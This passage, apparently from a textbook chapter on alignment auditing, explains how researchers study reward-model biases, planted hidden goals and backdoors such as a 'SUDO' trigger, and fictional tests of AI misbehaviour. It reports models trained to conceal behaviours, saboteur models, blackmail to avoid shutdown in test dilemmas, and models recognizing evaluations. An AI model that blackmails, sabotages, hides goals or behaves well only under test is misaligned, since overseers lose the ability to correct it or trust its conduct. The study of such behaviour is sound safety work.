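A model can improve on most questions and still get worse overall. Across all the questions, the model was more sycophantic after preference training than before, possibly because a model has less room to improve on questions it already handles well. Suppose that on 65 of 100 questions, correcting a mistake earns the higher reward, and the model endorses the mistake 5% of the time. On the other 35, endorsing the mistake earns the higher reward, and the model does so 30% of the time. If the score gap is 0.5 in both cases and λ is 0.25, training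 lowers the rate on the 65 questions from 5% to 0.7% but raises it on the 35 from 30% to 76%. The overall rate nearly doubles, from 14% to 27%.

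## Auditing what a reward model and its language model have learned

Training on the same reward model can improve some answers and worsen others, so developers need to know which features of an answer raise its score. They can examine the preference labels, the reward model trained on them, or the language model trained to score well on that reward model. Even a complete description of the labels would leave out some of what the language model has learned. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models that received identical alignment training ended up with different values because they had first trained on different documents about how they should behave.

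### Describing a preference dataset in words

Constitutional AI uses written principles to produce labels. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) reversed the process, searching for principles that reproduce existing labels.

A language model is given a pair of answers and the recorded choice, and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". A program then merges near-duplicates. The language model applies each remaining principle to every pair, and either picks the answer that the principle favours or marks the principle as irrelevant. The method drops principles that are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs and ranks the rest by the number of recorded choices they match minus the number they contradict. A principle that matches 240 of 400 relevant pairs scores 80, while one that matches 85 of 100 scores 70,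 so the method can rank a broad principle above a more accurate one.

Findeis and colleagues reversed every label in a set of human choices to test whether the method could find preferences that differed from the language model's. When asked only to pick the better answer, the language model matched 34% of the reversed labels. When given principles extracted from half the data, it matched 61% of the labels in the other half.

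They then looked for biases in about 13,000 choices from three datasets. The answer with a numbered list was chosen in between 62% and 73% of the relevant choices. The answer that put neutrality ahead of information was chosen 58% of the time in PRISM but only 41% of the time in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers.

Findeis and colleagues caution that a principle can match people's choices without having caused them, and that different sets of principles may fit the same data equally well. The method keeps principles that reproduce the labels, so it adds no outside evidence about what the labels should have been.

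*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) starts from the differences between paired answers. A program converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one list from the other. A small neural network called a *sparse autoencoder* rewrites each difference as a combination of a few recurring patterns, called features. It learns 32 features for each dataset, of which about four are active in a typical pair. A language model then reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the difference in words.

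The steps so far don't use the labels, so they can show which preferences a dataset can measure before anyone pays for ratings. If the two answers in every pair are equally formal, no number of labels will reveal a preference for formality. The last step is a regression that estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen when both answers have the same number of words.

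| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| Anthropic's public comparisons | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| Anthropic's public comparisons | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 points |

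Chatbot Arena voters disliked refusals, while Anthropic's raters preferred them when the request was violent or illegal. Developers commonly mix the two datasets, so they train on conflicting labels.

Across the seven datasets, the features predicted choices with an average AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.77 for a reward model, so they miss much of what a reward model can learn. The researchers tried to remove questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, so the results concern taste and values.

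To check the descriptions, the researchers had a second language model use each one to judge 300 new pairs, and they dropped any description whose judgments were not significantly correlated with the feature's activity. They also used written explanations that some Community Alignment raters had given for their choices. In 60.4% of 5,000 pairs, an AI judge matched the explanation to at least one of the active features, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random. The high rate for random features suggests that the matching was loose, but the gap is large. The method had never used the explanations, so they are evidence from outside the label that the features resemble the reasons people give.

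The 34-point penalty for sustainability describes the labels correctly, but it could be misread as a sign that the raters did not care about the environment. Movva and colleagues read the answers and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to what the user had asked, and 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model might still learn to mark down any mention of sustainability, including in answers to people who want to reduce their emissions. Finding this problem required a survey of the raters and a reading of the prompts, because the labels alone would not have shown it.

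The person who made the choice is another source of outside evidence. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) describe a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. The student probably wanted small classes, but the choice fits equally well with a preference for names early in the alphabet. Their system displays the preferences it infers from each choice and lets the person remove or change them.

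They tested it in two experiments, one on moral dilemmas with 450 people and one on films with 449. Limiting the model to a small set of named dimensions improved its predictions of people's other choices, and using people's corrections improved the predictions further. Chatbot answers may be harder to describe this way, because the dimensions the system found accounted for only 6% of the variation among them, compared with 14% to 17% for dilemmas, films and wines.

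### What repeated questions miss

Repeating or rewording items can expose raters who contradict themselves, as Ghafouri and colleagues found. But a repeated rating comes from the same process as the first, so agreement between the two shows that the ratings are reliable but not that they are valid.

Suppose a user writes that they have failed an exam. Answer A explains how to retake it, and answer B consoles them. Of 100 raters, 60 take "helpful" to mean informative and choose A, while 40 take it to mean supportive and choose B. The reward model learns to score A higher by log(60/40), or about 0.4. If the designers meant "supportive", 60% of the labels are wrong. A consistency check would not detect the error, because each rater makes the same choice again a month later and when the wording changes.

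Finding such raters requires comparing people with each other. One method is *differential item functioning*, a statistical test of whether groups who answer most questions alike diverge on particular ones. Here, the two groups might agree about recipes and spreadsheet formulas but split over the exam. Movva and colleagues similarly estimated separate preferences for each rater. Most people in Community Alignment preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. A split like this could reflect different tastes or different ideas of what the question meant, and the simplest way to find out is to ask the raters.

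### Answers that differ in one feature

In a paired-answer test, an auditor changes one feature of an answer and compares the reward model's scores for the two versions. The test can separate the effects of features that occur together in a dataset. For example, if long answers also tend to contain lists, the auditor can reformat part of an answer as a list without adding words.

Shapira and colleagues ran a looser version of this test, in which the answers endorsing a user's mistake and those correcting it could also differ in other ways. They found that reward models often favoured the endorsing answers.

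*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tests whether reward models' preferences change with features that should not matter. One procedure finds the words that most affect a score, has a language model replace them with near-synonyms, and repeats this until the preference flips. Another adds a stock phrase to an answer. For a question about when the Declaration of Independence was officially signed, a reward model preferred "August 2, 1776" to "July 4, 1776". Its preference reversed after the researchers added a warning that the first answer might be harmful or misleading and a note that the second was helpful and safe.

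Because the rewording continues until a preference flips, successful examples show that rewording can cause errors in reward models, but not how often ordinary variations in wording do. The test also depends on the assumption, which is open to question, that people's preferences would stay the same after the edit. If they changed too, the reward model made no mistake. For instance, a person who does not know the date might reasonably trust an answer less if it comes with a warning. In another example, an answer to someone who drinks to feel better begins "Wow" after rewording, which a rater could find flippant.

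### Features inside the reward model

Sparse autoencoders can also examine how a reward model arrives at a score. Before it produces the score, the model represents an answer as a list of thousands of numbers, x. Each number usually contributes to many unrelated concepts, so reading them one at a time reveals little. The autoencoder translates x into a much longer list of features, z, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from them:

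z = TopK(W(x − b))

x̂ = Vz + b

TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts W, V and b so that the rebuilt list x̂ is as close as possible to x. Because only a few features are active for any answer, each is more likely to correspond to something a person can name.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of such features:

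score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

An auditor can then calculate each feature's contribution. One feature that responded to calculations and programming had a weight of +0.0008, so an activity of 500 would add 0.4 to the score. Setting its weight to zero would remove that contribution without changing the score of any answer in which the feature was inactive. The feature descriptions are less certain than the weights. GPT-4o wrote them from texts that activated each feature, and its description of this one also included stories with a technical theme.

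Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, looked for features related to safety in reward models trained on about 102,000 comparisons. If h⁺ and h⁻ are a feature's total activity in chosen and rejected answers, its contrast is

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

where C is a constant that prevents rarely active features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o rated how relevant the highest-contrast features were to safety, from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept 32 features that it rated 5.

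To check GPT-4o's ratings, people rated 500 randomly chosen features using the same example texts. Their ratings matched GPT-4o's for over 80% of the features and never differed by more than two points. This is good evidence that GPT-4o can tell whether a text concerns safety, but weaker evidence about how a feature affects the score.

GPT-4o described the feature with the highest contrast as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. Its reported contrast was +0.59, which means it was more active in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones. From the description alone, we can't tell whether the raters had a poor idea of safety or the feature also responds to refusals, which often mention the harm in question.

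Shi and colleagues ran a stronger check by intervening on the training data. They found the comparisons that most favoured the safety features, reversed a small share of those labels and trained new reward models. The models did much worse on a safety benchmark, while their scores for ordinary chat hardly changed. Discarding the comparisons that scored lowest on the same features improved safety. The benchmark is separate from the training labels, so it provides outside evidence suggesting that the 32 features are related to safety.

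### Whether length is padding or thoroughness

An auditor can use these methods to show that a feature raises the score, but needs a statement of the intended concept, or a second measure of it, to decide that the feature is unintended. Length is a good test of this claim because researchers often treat a preference for long answers as a bias.

Findeis and colleagues report such a bias. The principle of choosing the answer that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 57.1% of choices in Chatbot Arena and 57.7% in PRISM. But the language model marked the principle as relevant to about 97% of pairs in both datasets. Since it is unlikely that nearly every pair contained an answer that was *too* long, the model probably picked the longer one. If so, the figures show that people slightly preferred longer answers, but they don't show that those answers were overly long.

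Imagine testing the longer and shorter answers on people who have a task to complete, such as fixing a printer.

| | Longer answers are more thorough | Longer answers contain padding |
|---|---|---|
| Raters choose the longer answer | 57% | 57% |
| Users fix the printer with the longer answer | 80% | 65% |
| Users fix the printer with the shorter answer | 65% | 65% |

The preference labels are consistent with both columns, just as the arrest records were consistent with both even and uneven policing. The users' results distinguish the columns, and they come from a different process than the labels. These results need not measure helpfulness perfectly, as long as their errors differ from the raters'.

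A paired-answer test can show whether a reward model rewards length, useful detail or both, but the auditor must first decide which details are useful. Suppose a reward model gives an answer about a medicine a score of 1.0. Adding 100 words of repetition raises the score to 1.3, while adding 100 words about dangerous drug combinations instead raises it to 1.8. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the longer answer would beat the original 57% of the time in the first case and 69% in the second. By the auditor's classification, the reward model rewards both length and useful detail, but a pharmacist might regard the warning as padding too.

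The choice of statistical controls also depends on that decision. Movva and colleagues hold word count constant to make the effects of other features easier to see. If people choose long answers because those answers are thorough, this control attributes some of the appeal of thoroughness to word count. They describe the control as optional, and whether to use it depends on whether the designers regard length as part of helpfulness.

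Findeis and colleagues extracted principles from the preferences of two groups of PRISM raters born in different regions. One group seemed to favour concise answers and the other more detailed ones. The samples were small, at 30 and 80 pairs, but even a large sample would not show which group's preference a company ought to adopt.

A clear statement of what the designers want can sometimes settle whether a reward is intended, without an experiment. If a company decides that its voice assistant should answer in under 50 words, a reward for longer answers is unintended by definition. A statement that answers should be "helpful" is too vague to settle whether that reward is intended.

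Movva and colleagues read examples from Chatbot Arena and found that many of the rejected answers had correctly refused toxic requests. They reversed up to 1,000 of the labels in which the refusal feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%, and its performance on other tests did not suffer. The autoencoder found the pattern, but Movva and colleagues reversed the labels because of their view about which requests a chatbot should refuse. A developer who thought that the site's users should decide would have kept the original labels.

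Some features are so plainly irrelevant that nobody needs a statement about them. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* shows that a reward model trained on tampered data can reverse its preference when the single word "SUDO" appears in the prompt, and everyone agrees that this word has no bearing on which answer is better. Length, politeness and caution are harder cases because people have reasons to want them in some answers and not in others.

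### Searching for a planted objective

Auditors of a finished language model have to search more widely, because an unwanted behaviour may appear only in certain conversations. To test how well auditors search, Samuel Marks and colleagues proposed *auditing games* in 2025, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden goal and others try to discover it.

Human auditors can play a given game only once, since afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that replayed the game many times. It could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal features. The agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts, and it often failed because it had fixed on a mistaken early idea. When another agent combined the findings of many parallel attempts, the success rate rose to 42%. Pooling helps because different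 attempts explore different ideas. If ten attempts were independent and each had a 13% chance of success, there would be a 75% chance that at least one was right, though the combining agent would still have to recognize the right answer.

A later, larger test, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), gave each of 56 models one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations or secret loyalty to a country. The researchers planted each behaviour with either example conversations or invented documents describing it, then trained the models not to admit to it. According to their summary of the work, models trained on documents admitted the behaviour in about half of the test prompts before this second step. The more effective method of training them not to admit it reduced this to about 2%.

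An AI agent investigated each model and submitted ten guesses. If any of the ten was right, the attempt counted as a success.

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a tool that has the model continue varied pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a tool that has the model write messages as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

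One model praised researchers from Anthropic effusively and treated everyone else normally. An agent that could only chat with the model had little reason to claim to work at Anthropic. When the tool had the model write users' messages, some of the messages began by introducing the user as an Anthropic researcher, which pointed the agent to the trigger.

Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, although in one case the features they listed about AI governance led the agent to a model that argued against AI regulation. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without improving the agent's success rate. Agents used some tools too rarely, chased false leads or failed to draw the right conclusion from the evidence.

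Success also depended greatly on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The text-continuation tool found over 80% of behaviours planted with documents, but the gains for those planted with example conversations were modest and largely vanished after the stronger training against admission. A preference for agreement or length learned from thousands of ratings may differ from both kinds, because it could affect nearly every answer slightly and be present in every model an auditor might use for comparison. Anthropic acknowledges that planted behaviours may not represent those that arise in ordinary training.

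The researchers can check the results of these audits against outside evidence because they know which behaviours they planted. A real audit has no such answer key. If an agent submits ten guesses about an ordinary model, its developers get ten descriptions of behaviour, some of them accurate, with no indication of which are faults. In AuditBench, the chat-only agent found one behaviour, concern for animal welfare, in 60 of 64 attempts. The researchers counted it as a hidden behaviour because they had planted it. Another company might want its chatbot to mention animal welfare, and for that company the same finding would be evidence that training had worked.

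An audit should also be able to clear a sound model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested this by mixing three models trained to sabotage Anthropic with two harmless ones. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the harmless models. The sample was small, and the saboteurs had not been trained to hide.

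### Tests unlike the training data

Developers can decide in advance what a model should never do and test for that, instead of searching for unknown behaviours. To write such a test, they have to define the intended concept separately from the training labels. The test becomes less reliable if they train the model on similar cases.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that place a model in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. In the others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average.

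Kutasov and colleagues first generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on about 10,000 responses in which it had behaved well. The misbehaviour rate fell only to 15%. The result was worse when they chose the responses with the reward model from Anthropic's preference training. They think this reward model, like the language model, had not learned well what good behaviour looked like in such situations, which differed greatly from ordinary chat.

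Next, they generated new responses with extra instructions that encouraged the model to reason about its values, and removed those instructions before training. The rate of misbehaviour on the test fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. But training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits covering a wider range of situations.

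A very different dataset did better. In it, a *user* asks for advice about a dilemma they face, and the model gives a thoughtful reply based on Anthropic's constitution. About 3 million words and word fragments of this material lowered the misbehaviour rate on the test as much as 85 million of the test-like material. The dataset also produced the best overall result on the separate audit. The quality of the replies mattered a great deal: the misbehaviour rate was 19% without a final step in which a model rewrote each reply to fit the constitution.

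| Training data | Misbehaviour on the dilemmas | Separate audit |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 22% | Starting point |
| Dilemmas like the test, larger set | About 1% | Did not improve |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | About 1% | Best overall result |

The dilemma test alone cannot distinguish the middle row from the bottom row. When a model has been trained on similar cases, a low score on the test shows that it has learned what the training data contained, just as high accuracy on held-out arrest records does. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it can hide misbehaviour without reducing it much.

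The separate audit covers a finite set of situations. Anthropic designed both the audit and the training data, so the same oversight could affect both. The researchers also say that their methods cannot rule out that a model would act harmfully in some situations.

### Models that recognize a test

A recidivism model gives a file the same score whether a court or an auditor submits it, but a language model may respond differently if the prompt contains signs of a test, such as implausibly convenient blackmail material. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the OpenAI system card's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of detecting that it was being evaluated.

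Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations that it treats as real and never in those it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes half of the tests, auditors measure a rate of 5%. If a new version recognizes 90% of them, auditors measure 1%, even though the model misbehaves just as often outside tests. Running more tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

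As a precaution, Kutasov and colleagues used models whose initial training had ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario. The models therefore could not have been recalling the published scenario, but they could still respond to signs that it was contrived. The researchers suspect that Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way science fiction about AI usually goes. If so, part of the original 22% was also a response to the artificial setting, and a test can overstate misbehaviour as well as understate it.

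Games with planted objectives only partly address this. The AuditBench models had learned not to admit their behaviours, but they still displayed them when a test created the right conditions, so an auditor's success with them is weak evidence that the auditor would catch a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test. Catching such a model would require evidence of how it behaves when nothing suggests an evaluation, such as records of its ordinary use. Someone would still have to judge those records against what the designers intended.
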